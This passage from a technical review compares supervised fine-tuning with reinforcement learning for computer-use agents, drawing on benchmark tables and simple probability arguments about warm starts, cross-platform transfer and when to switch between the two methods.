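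RL also helped more when the model could revise its answer several times after feedback from a verifier. On the text card game with new values, RL with ten rounds of checking raised the score by 5.99 points, while RL with a single round raised it by 0.48. Much of the gain on that task therefore depended on the chance to try again, which a computer-use agent has only if its mistakes are visible on the screen.

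Chu and colleagues found limits to RL too. Without any SFT, every RL run on the card game failed because the model's rambling answers made it impossible to extract a reward. RL also couldn't restore performance on new rules when it started from a model that had been given too much SFT.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL usually generalises better, looks for the cause in the training data, and proposes filtering the SFT examples to close the gap. It also notes that relatively small models can learn reasoning better by imitating a stronger model than through RL. OS-Helix is a further counterexample to the idea that SFT merely memorises, since leaving out all demonstrations from the tested application areas barely changed its score.

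### Moving an agent from Ubuntu to Windows

Yang and colleagues also tested OS-Helix on WindowsAgentArena, although all its desktop training took place on Ubuntu. In the main text, they report that the RL model beat the untrained Qwen3.5-27B by 23.05 points. But that baseline could only click and type, while OS-Helix could also run code. The appendix gives the untrained model's score with the same code tool. Compared with that score, the gain from training is 7.46 points, and the other 15.59 points came from adding the tool.

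| Success rate (%) | All tasks | Office | Web | Windows settings and files | VS Code | VLC | Utilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, screen only | 40.82 | 30.23 | 36.33 | 62.50 | 50.00 | 28.41 | 50.00 |
| Untrained, with code | 56.41 | 41.86 | 63.00 | 83.33 | 54.17 | 42.70 | 66.67 |
| After SFT, with code | 57.95 | 39.53 | 66.33 | 91.67 | 54.17 | 39.75 | 75.00 |
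| After RL, with code | 63.87 | 39.53 | 76.33 | 75.00 | 73.91 | 65.81 | 75.00 |

On Windows, SFT added 1.54 points and RL added 5.92, about four fifths of the total gain. On Ubuntu, most of the gain came from SFT.

The RL gain is about nine of 154 tasks, and the paper gives no confidence interval for it. The group scores suggest that after RL the agent solved at least 13 tasks it had failed before and failed at least four it had solved, which implies a standard error of 2.6 percentage points or more. The gain is therefore at most about 2.3 standard errors, so RL probably helped, but this is not certain.

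The gains from SFT failed to carry over mainly in office work. SFT had raised the office score by 33 points on Ubuntu, but on Windows the score fell slightly. The agent had learned to use both Python and Bash, the usual command language on Ubuntu, but the Windows test allowed only Python. In failed attempts, it often chose a sensible approach and then wrote commands in the style of Bash. This resembles the street-navigation test, in which the model kept using the action vocabulary from its training.

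RL's gains on Windows were in web browsers, the code editor VS Code and the media player VLC. The same kinds of software account for much of its improvement on Ubuntu. On operating-system tasks, RL raised the Ubuntu score but lowered the Windows score by about 17 points, or four tasks. The agent may therefore have carried over skill with particular programs that exist on both systems, rather than a general ability to handle new software.

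### From imitation websites to a new benchmark

Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen models on CUA-Gym's desktop applications and 94 imitation websites, then tested them on WebArena, a browser benchmark with a different set of imitation websites.

| Model | Test | Untrained | Trained | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | OSWorld-Verified | 54.5% | 62.1% | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | WebArena | 40.8% | 44.5% | 3.7 |
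| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | OSWorld-Verified | 62.2% | 72.6% | 10.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | WebArena | 54.0% | 56.0% | 2.0 |

The larger model improved more on the familiar software in OSWorld-Verified but less on the unfamiliar tasks in WebArena. The WebArena gains are modest, and the largest training runs used a single random seed.

The gains also can't be credited to RL alone. Before RL, the team used SFT to train the models on 3,578 curated successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it doesn't report their WebArena scores at that stage. In a related experiment, the smaller model scored about 53% on OSWorld-Verified after SFT, compared with 54.5% untrained, which suggests that SFT added nothing there and RL produced the entire gain. But the baseline is uncertain. When Yang and colleagues tested the same untrained model using only the screen, it scored 39.2%. From that baseline, SFT would have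 added about 14 points and RL about nine.

ByteDance also presents UI-TARS-2's improvement on desktop and phone tasks as transfer, because its RL tasks were mostly in web browsers. However, the final agent merges several RL models, including one that practised with terminals and other tools, which makes the source of the improvement less clear. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* includes a cleaner experiment on finding information. One agent practised through the screen alone, and another split the same amount of practice between the screen and a version with extra tools. The second agent did better even when restricted to the screen. This shows that skills learned in RL can carry over between ways of operating a computer, but it doesn't show that SFT would transfer less.

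### Why practice might transfer better than imitation

One possible reason is that RL changes a model less. Suppose the right action on some screen has a probability p of 1%, and treat each action as a single choice. SFT gives a demonstrated action a push of 1 − p, or 0.99. In the simplest form of RL, with a reward of 1 for the right action and 0 for the others, the average push is p(1 − p), or about 0.01, because the model must choose the action before it can learn from it. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which raises the average push to about 0.1, a tenth of the push from SFT.

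RL mostly adjusts actions the model already takes, so it is less likely than SFT to overwrite general skills the model needs on unfamiliar software. But it is also slow to discover actions the model almost never tries. RL's reliance on existing behavior could therefore explain both why it transfers better and why it adds few new abilities. SFT can teach a rare action quickly, but it also pushes the model towards the demonstrator's incidental habits.

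In reinforcement learning, an agent also encounters its own mistakes, which demonstrations mostly leave out. The habits it learns from these mistakes may carry over to unfamiliar programs. Checking whether a click worked, for example, is useful in any program, unlike a memorised path through LibreOffice's menus.

Other differences between the stages could produce the same pattern. OS-Helix and ComputerRL both used a much lower learning rate for RL than for SFT, which may partly explain why their models changed less during RL. RL also began after SFT had already taught the agent how to format its actions and when to use code. OS-Helix didn't test an RL-only model on Windows, so we don't know whether RL would have helped there without SFT.

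The range of training tasks also matters. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 3,000 demonstrations from either 10 or 80 imitation websites. The model scored modestly higher on OSWorld-Verified when trained on 80 sites, and doubling the number of demonstrations from those sites raised the score further. If an RL stage covers more kinds of task than the SFT stage before it, the extra variety could explain some of its better transfer.

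The control missing from the ablations would also help explain RL's benefit on unfamiliar tasks. Researchers could keep training an SFT model on its own successes on the RL tasks, using the same low learning rate as the RL model, and then compare the two on an unfamiliar operating system. If the SFT model did as well, the benefit would come from learning on the agent's own attempts. If the RL model did better, the way RL weights successes and failures would matter too.

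## How much imitation to do before reinforcement learning begins

If RL mostly strengthens actions a model already takes, the model needs to have learned some useful actions before RL begins. Imitation can teach it those actions, but it can also narrow the range of actions the model tries. Switching to RL too early or too late can therefore lower the final score.

### Why RL needs a competent start

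Under GRPO, a group of attempts changes the model only if the attempts earn different rewards. Suppose the reward is 1 or 0 and the model completes a task with probability p. All eight attempts succeed with probability p⁸ and all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, so the chance of mixed results is:

P(mixed) = 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

A group of eight attempts is mixed if it contains both successes and failures. At a success rate of 1%, the chance of a mixed group is about 8% (1 − 0.99⁸ − 0.01⁸). At 30%, it is about 94% (1 − 0.7⁸ − 0.3⁸). If an attempt takes nine minutes, as in SCALECUA, the 1% model uses about 15.5 hours of desktop time for each mixed group, while the 30% model uses about 1.3 hours.

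Early gains in success rate make the most difference. The chance that a group of eight attempts has mixed results is 34% at a success rate of 5%, 57% at 10% and 83% at 20%, while going from 30% to 50% adds only five points. By this calculation, a short supervised stage could be enough to make RL workable. Larger groups are a poor substitute for that stage. With 64 attempts per task, the 1% model gets mixed results 47% of the time, but it needs about 135 attempts for each mixed group, compared with 104 in groups of eight.

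The average success rate doesn't show how many groups are mixed, though. If an agent has a 30% chance of completing each task, 94% of its groups are mixed. If it always completes the same 30% of tasks and always fails the rest, none of its groups are mixed, so it learns nothing from GRPO.

*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) describes RL runs started from five points in a single SFT run. When RL began after 21% of the SFT steps, the reward stayed at zero throughout for all three model designs. When it began after 43%, two of the three began to learn.

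### What a warm start added in WildAWM

Researchers use "warm start" and "cold start" interchangeably for a short supervised stage before RL. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of this stage for a computer-use agent. Their system, WildAWM, generates simulated personal computers along with tasks and verifiers. Each task requires the agent to use the screen, the command line and a set of tools it calls directly.

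The team fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for three passes on 100 trajectories from GLM-5.2, a stronger open model. They then ran up to 64 steps of RL on 208 other tasks, with four attempts at each. They also applied the same RL to the original model without the fine-tuning. The table gives scores on eight benchmarks outside the training data.

| Benchmark | Starting model | RL only | SFT, then RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
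| Online-Mind2Web | 69.60 | 66.29 | 80.77 |
| WebArena | 53.54 | 57.96 | 67.26 |
| QwenClawBench (assistant tasks) | 57.86 | 59.74 | 61.44 |
| ClawEval (assistant tasks) | 38.00 | 51.67 | 54.67 |
| CUA-Gym | 53.73 | 68.34 | 65.95 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 33.16 | 42.78 | 49.22 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 13.22 | 13.54 | 21.73 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 23.57 | 24.59 | 26.31 |
| Average | 42.84 | 48.11 | 53.42 |

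Removing the warm start lowered the average by 5.31 points, the largest drop in the team's RL ablations. Removing partial credit lowered it by 2.25 points, and removing the penalty for badly formatted actions lowered it by 1.24. RL alone still produced about half of the full gain. It did slightly better than the full recipe on CUA-Gym but added almost nothing on the long tasks of OSWorld 2.0.

In WildAWM, RL alone also compared well with SFT alone, solving 47% of tasks within 120 steps on CUA-Gym, OSWorld-Verified and WebArena combined, against about 45% for SFT. The model trained with both stages solved 54%. In OS-Helix, RL alone added only 1.7 points. WildAWM's small number of demonstrations may explain part of the difference, since 100 trajectories leave more for the model to learn during RL.

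The warm start probably helped partly by making success more common. The team also trained a 4-billion-parameter model, and SFT raised its success rate on held-out WildAWM tasks from 0.38% to 21.59%. At those rates, the chance that a group of four attempts has mixed results rises from 1.5% to 62%. These figures are only illustrative, because the RL-only test used the larger model and WildAWM's partial credit makes ties less common.

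Demonstrations also taught the model to switch tools more often, which RL alone did not do. GLM-5.2 often switches between the screen, the command line and other tools. SFT raised the share of consecutive actions that switched tools from 18.4% to 24.7%, and the share was 25.5% after the RL that followed. RL alone lowered it to 15.7%, and fine-tuning the starting model on its own successes lowered it to 15.8%. This is probably because the model's early successes rarely involved switching, so training on them reinforced staying with one tool.

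### Agents that went straight to RL

In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) trained agents by RL without collecting new demonstrations. GPT-4o wrote the practice tasks, and a vision-language model judged the attempts. But both starting models had already learned from demonstrations. UI-TARS-7B-DPO had been through SFT and preference training, and Aguvis-7B, a weaker agent, had been trained by imitation.

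On OSWorld, with a limit of 15 steps, UI-TARS rose from 17.7% to 20.2% and Aguvis from 3.0% to 4.9%. The training behind those gains included practice on the test tasks themselves, with rewards from the judge model. After practice on the generated tasks alone, the scores were 18.2% and 4.1%. The half-point gain for UI-TARS is well within the variation between runs. The gain for Aguvis is clearer, but it is only about four tasks.

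Aguvis could learn from such a low starting point partly because ZeroGUI used groups of 64 attempts. At a success rate of 3%, a group of 64 has an 86% chance of containing both successes and failures, compared with 22% for a group of eight. ZeroGUI therefore shows that RL can improve a weak agent without further SFT by using many attempts, but not that RL can replace the original imitation.

The same caution applies to recent general models. Qwen3.5-27B completes 46.5% of OSWorld-Verified tasks before any of the agent training in OS-Helix, so its developer had probably trained it on similar work. A team that skips SFT on such a model is relying on that earlier training.

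ZeroGUI also includes a test similar to the control that its main ablations lack. On OSWorld tasks in Chrome, Thunderbird and VLC, the agent scored 22.4% after fine-tuning on successes collected beforehand, 24.5% after fine-tuning on new successes collected as it improved, and 27.2% after RL. Yang, Su and colleagues attribute RL's lead to learning from failed attempts. The three applications cover only a small part of the benchmark, so the 2.7-point lead may reflect only a few tasks.

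Evidence from text-only models is mixed on whether SFT before RL helps. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports that, for agents that use tools, GRPO worked better without SFT first. In *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), a warm start on 600 of the model's own successful searches made early training more stable but lowered the score after RL. However, *InftyThink+* (2026) describes a reasoning model that improved at first under RL without a warm start, then collapsed as its output became increasingly random.

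The choice of tasks for the warm start may also matter. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), SFT on expert demonstrations raised the reward during later RL, but the score on held-out tasks fell back to that of the untrained model. Both stages used the same tasks, and the researchers suspect that SFT taught solutions specific to those tasks, which RL then reinforced. WildAWM used separate tasks for the two stages, which may have helped it avoid this problem.

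### When imitation goes on too long

Ning, Fang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agent-Omit* that too much SFT can cause a collapse during RL. They think SFT should teach the basic format of a task and leave deeper reasoning to RL. They base the warning on practical experience and report no scores for the collapsed runs. Their agents also work entirely in text, on tasks such as web search, online shopping and simulated science experiments, so the paper doesn't establish how much SFT is too much for an agent that reads screenshots.

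The successful runs used three to five passes through a few thousand supervised examples. SFT raised Qwen3-8B's average success rate across five environments by about nine points, and RL added about ten more.

One likely cause is that entropy falls before RL begins. The more closely an agent copies its demonstrations, the less its attempts vary, even if its average score rises. Lai and colleagues therefore started RL from an early SFT checkpoint.

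*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) measured this effect in a small coding model. Longer SFT raised the model's score before RL but lowered its entropy. Versions that scored higher with one attempt before RL tended to reach a lower best score with ten attempts during RL (rank correlation −0.75). Selecting the SFT model with the highest score would therefore have given RL the worst starting point.

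This does not always happen. In the reasoning experiments of *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), RL generalised poorly when it began after 1,000 SFT steps and much better after 2,000. Continuing to 4,000 steps, by which time the model had almost memorised its training data, brought no further benefit but did no harm. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that switching to RL too early or too late gave worse results, and that the best time to switch was after the loss on held-out demonstrations had levelled off but before severe overfitting.

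SFT has gone too far only if the score after RL is lower than it would have been with less SFT. A smaller gain from RL is not enough to show this. *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025) reports that RL added less as the number of supervised passes increased, but that could simply mean that SFT had already taught some of what RL would have taught.

### Losing and recovering accuracy on the screen

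SFT can also damage a skill the starting model already has. In *HalluClear*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on about 9,000 examples to reduce errors such as describing a nonexistent button. They compared ordinary SFT with a version in which the model observes the screen, reasons about the task, chooses an action and checks it. They then applied RL to the model with this structured reasoning.

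The table gives results on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate elements in high-resolution screenshots of professional software, and on AndroidControl, which tests whether it chooses the right next action on a phone.

| Model | Test | Before | Ordinary SFT | Structured SFT | Structured SFT, then RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ScreenSpot-Pro | 22.58% | 17.29% | 18.28% | 31.31% |
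| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | AndroidControl | 47.22% | 58.77% | 62.61% | 66.72% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | ScreenSpot-Pro | 43.83% | 39.60% | 41.56% | 48.77% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | AndroidControl | 53.96% | 62.54% | 63.53% | 69.44% |

SFT made both models better at choosing actions but worse at locating elements in professional software. Jin and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting on a small dataset. Someone who looked only at the action scores would have missed the drop. RL then made the models better at locating elements than they had been before SFT.

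The difference between the two training signals may also have contributed. SFT trains the model to reproduce the exact coordinates in the recording, although a click a few pixels away would usually work as well. The RL reward accepts any click close enough to the recorded one, so it doesn't push the model towards one arbitrary point on a button. The team did not test this explanation, and continued SFT might also have recovered some of the accuracy.

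During this RL, the model proposed single actions for recorded screens rather than acting on a live computer, and rules compared each proposal with the recorded action. HalluClear therefore shows that this kind of feedback can repair damage from SFT, but it doesn't measure the effect of live practice. The team also didn't vary the amount of SFT, so the results don't identify a safe stopping point.

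### When to switch in a study of web agents

In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) looked for the best time to switch from SFT to reinforcement learning. They trained a student model, Llama 3.1 8B, on successful web-task attempts by a teacher model, Llama 3.3 70B. They saved the student at regular intervals during SFT and started a separate GRPO run from each saved version.

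They measured compute in exaFLOPs, each a billion billion calculations. For SFT, they counted the student's training and all of the teacher's attempts, including the failed ones they threw away. For RL, they counted the student's attempts and updates.

The study used two benchmarks. MiniWoB++ consists of simple web tasks that usually take two to five steps, such as picking a date. WorkArena has office tasks that take three to ten steps, such as ordering a laptop through a company website. The table gives success rates in percent on new versions of the training tasks and on tasks the student was not trained on.

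| Model | MiniWoB++, new versions | MiniWoB++, new tasks | WorkArena, new versions | WorkArena, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained student | 29.5 | 36.4 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| RL only | 43.5 | 43.5 | 8.0 | 11.5 |
| SFT only | 55.2 | 56.7 | 28.4 | 26.4 |
| SFT, then RL | 67.2 | 63.3 | 35.4 | 28.8 |
| Teacher | 63.2 | 61.9 | 36.0 | 44.0 |

On new versions of MiniWoB++ tasks, RL added 14 points without SFT and 12 points after it, so the student did not need SFT to benefit from RL. On new versions of WorkArena tasks, RL added nothing on its own but 7 points after SFT. A second student, Qwen2.5-7B, showed the same pattern on WorkArena, although it learned from its own successes instead of through GRPO. These results support the idea that a weak starting model needs SFT before RL. The WorkArena scores on unfamiliar tasks do not show this pattern, but they cover only seven tasks.

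The student's average success rate of 8.3% doesn't fully explain why RL alone failed on WorkArena. If every task were equally hard, half of all groups of eight attempts would still contain both successes and failures. The student's few successes were probably concentrated in easy tasks, leaving little to learn from in the others. Even after SFT and RL, 14 of 33 WorkArena tasks remained unsolved.

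On unfamiliar MiniWoB++ tasks, the best results came from switching from SFT to RL early, but not immediately. SFT alone reached its best score at about 11 exaFLOPs. A run that switched to RL matched that score at about 6 exaFLOPs, with roughly 45% less compute, so it must have switched less than 55% of the way to SFT's peak.

To choose training settings, Vattikonda and colleagues ran 1,370 configurations that varied ten settings, including the learning rate and batch size. They then drew 1,000 random samples of the completed runs and recorded which values appeared in the best run in each. This let them estimate how reliable each choice was without repeating every configuration.

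The best RL settings depended on how much SFT came first. Favouring tasks of a chosen difficulty, as SCALECUA does with Frontier Sampling, helped when RL began from the untrained student but hurt after SFT. PPO-style limits on updates tended to hurt after little SFT and help after more. A comparison that uses the same settings for every starting point can therefore favour one of them. The study's compute curves have this weakness because they use one set of settings throughout.

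The 45% saving may also be optimistic for a team training only one model. The curves average the best two of ten RL runs, to match an SFT run from the top tenth of its group. They don't count the runs a team would need to find good settings.

The switching point may not apply directly to agents that read screenshots, for three further reasons. The student models read the text structure of a web page and chose elements by name, so they did not have to learn where to click. Their tasks were also much shorter than many desktop tasks. Finally, measuring training by the amount of computation leaves out the desktop time that live attempts need. All three probably favour a longer supervised stage, but nobody has repeated the experiment on a desktop benchmark with a comparable range of switching points.

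### Demonstrations or practice on a fixed budget

Suppose a team has 1,000 practice tasks and enough machine time for 8,000 attempts, or eight per task. It can use those attempts to train its own agent with RL or to collect demonstrations from a stronger teacher. The table shows what the team would get if all the tasks were equally hard. The success rates are invented, and the last column assumes a verifier that never rejects a success but wrongly passes 10% of failures.

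| Who attempts the tasks | Real successes | Tasks with mixed results | Share of passes that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent at 1% | 80 | 77 | 91% |
| Agent at 30% | 2,400 | 942 | 19% |
| Teacher at 60% | 4,800 | not needed for SFT | 6% |

For the agent with a 1% success rate, demonstrations are a much better use of the budget. The teacher produces 60 times as many successes and solves almost every task at least once. Even if each of its attempts cost ten times as much, the team would get 480 demonstrations for the same money as the agent's 80 successes. The verifier's errors also matter more at this stage, because most of the weak agent's attempts that it passed would be failures, and RL would mainly reinforce mistakes.

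At 30%, the choice is closer. The agent gets useful comparisons on nearly every task, and its attempts include the mistakes it actually makes. The teacher still produces twice as many successes, but many of these may show things the agent can already do, which would fit the diminishing returns from extra demonstrations in OS-Helix. A team could spend a tenth of its budget on each option and compare the results on held-out tasks.

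If the agent later reaches 55%, it will produce 4,400 successes from the same budget, almost as many as the teacher, and its failures are useful too. With an accurate verifier, practice is then probably the better use of the budget. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training methods for language models, similarly recommends beginning with SFT when good expert data exists and adding RL when a reliable reward is available.

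A team without a stronger teacher reaches that point sooner. It can pay people to demonstrate the tasks its agent never completes and use reinforcement learning for the rest. If its verifier is poor, improving it may help more than either, since the same program filters demonstrations and assigns rewards during reinforcement learning.

Neither option helps much with tasks that both the agent and the teacher fail. In WildAWM, none of the trained models clearly improved on the quarter of tasks that were hardest for frontier models. For such tasks, a team needs a better teacher or a way to break them into parts that the agent can sometimes complete.
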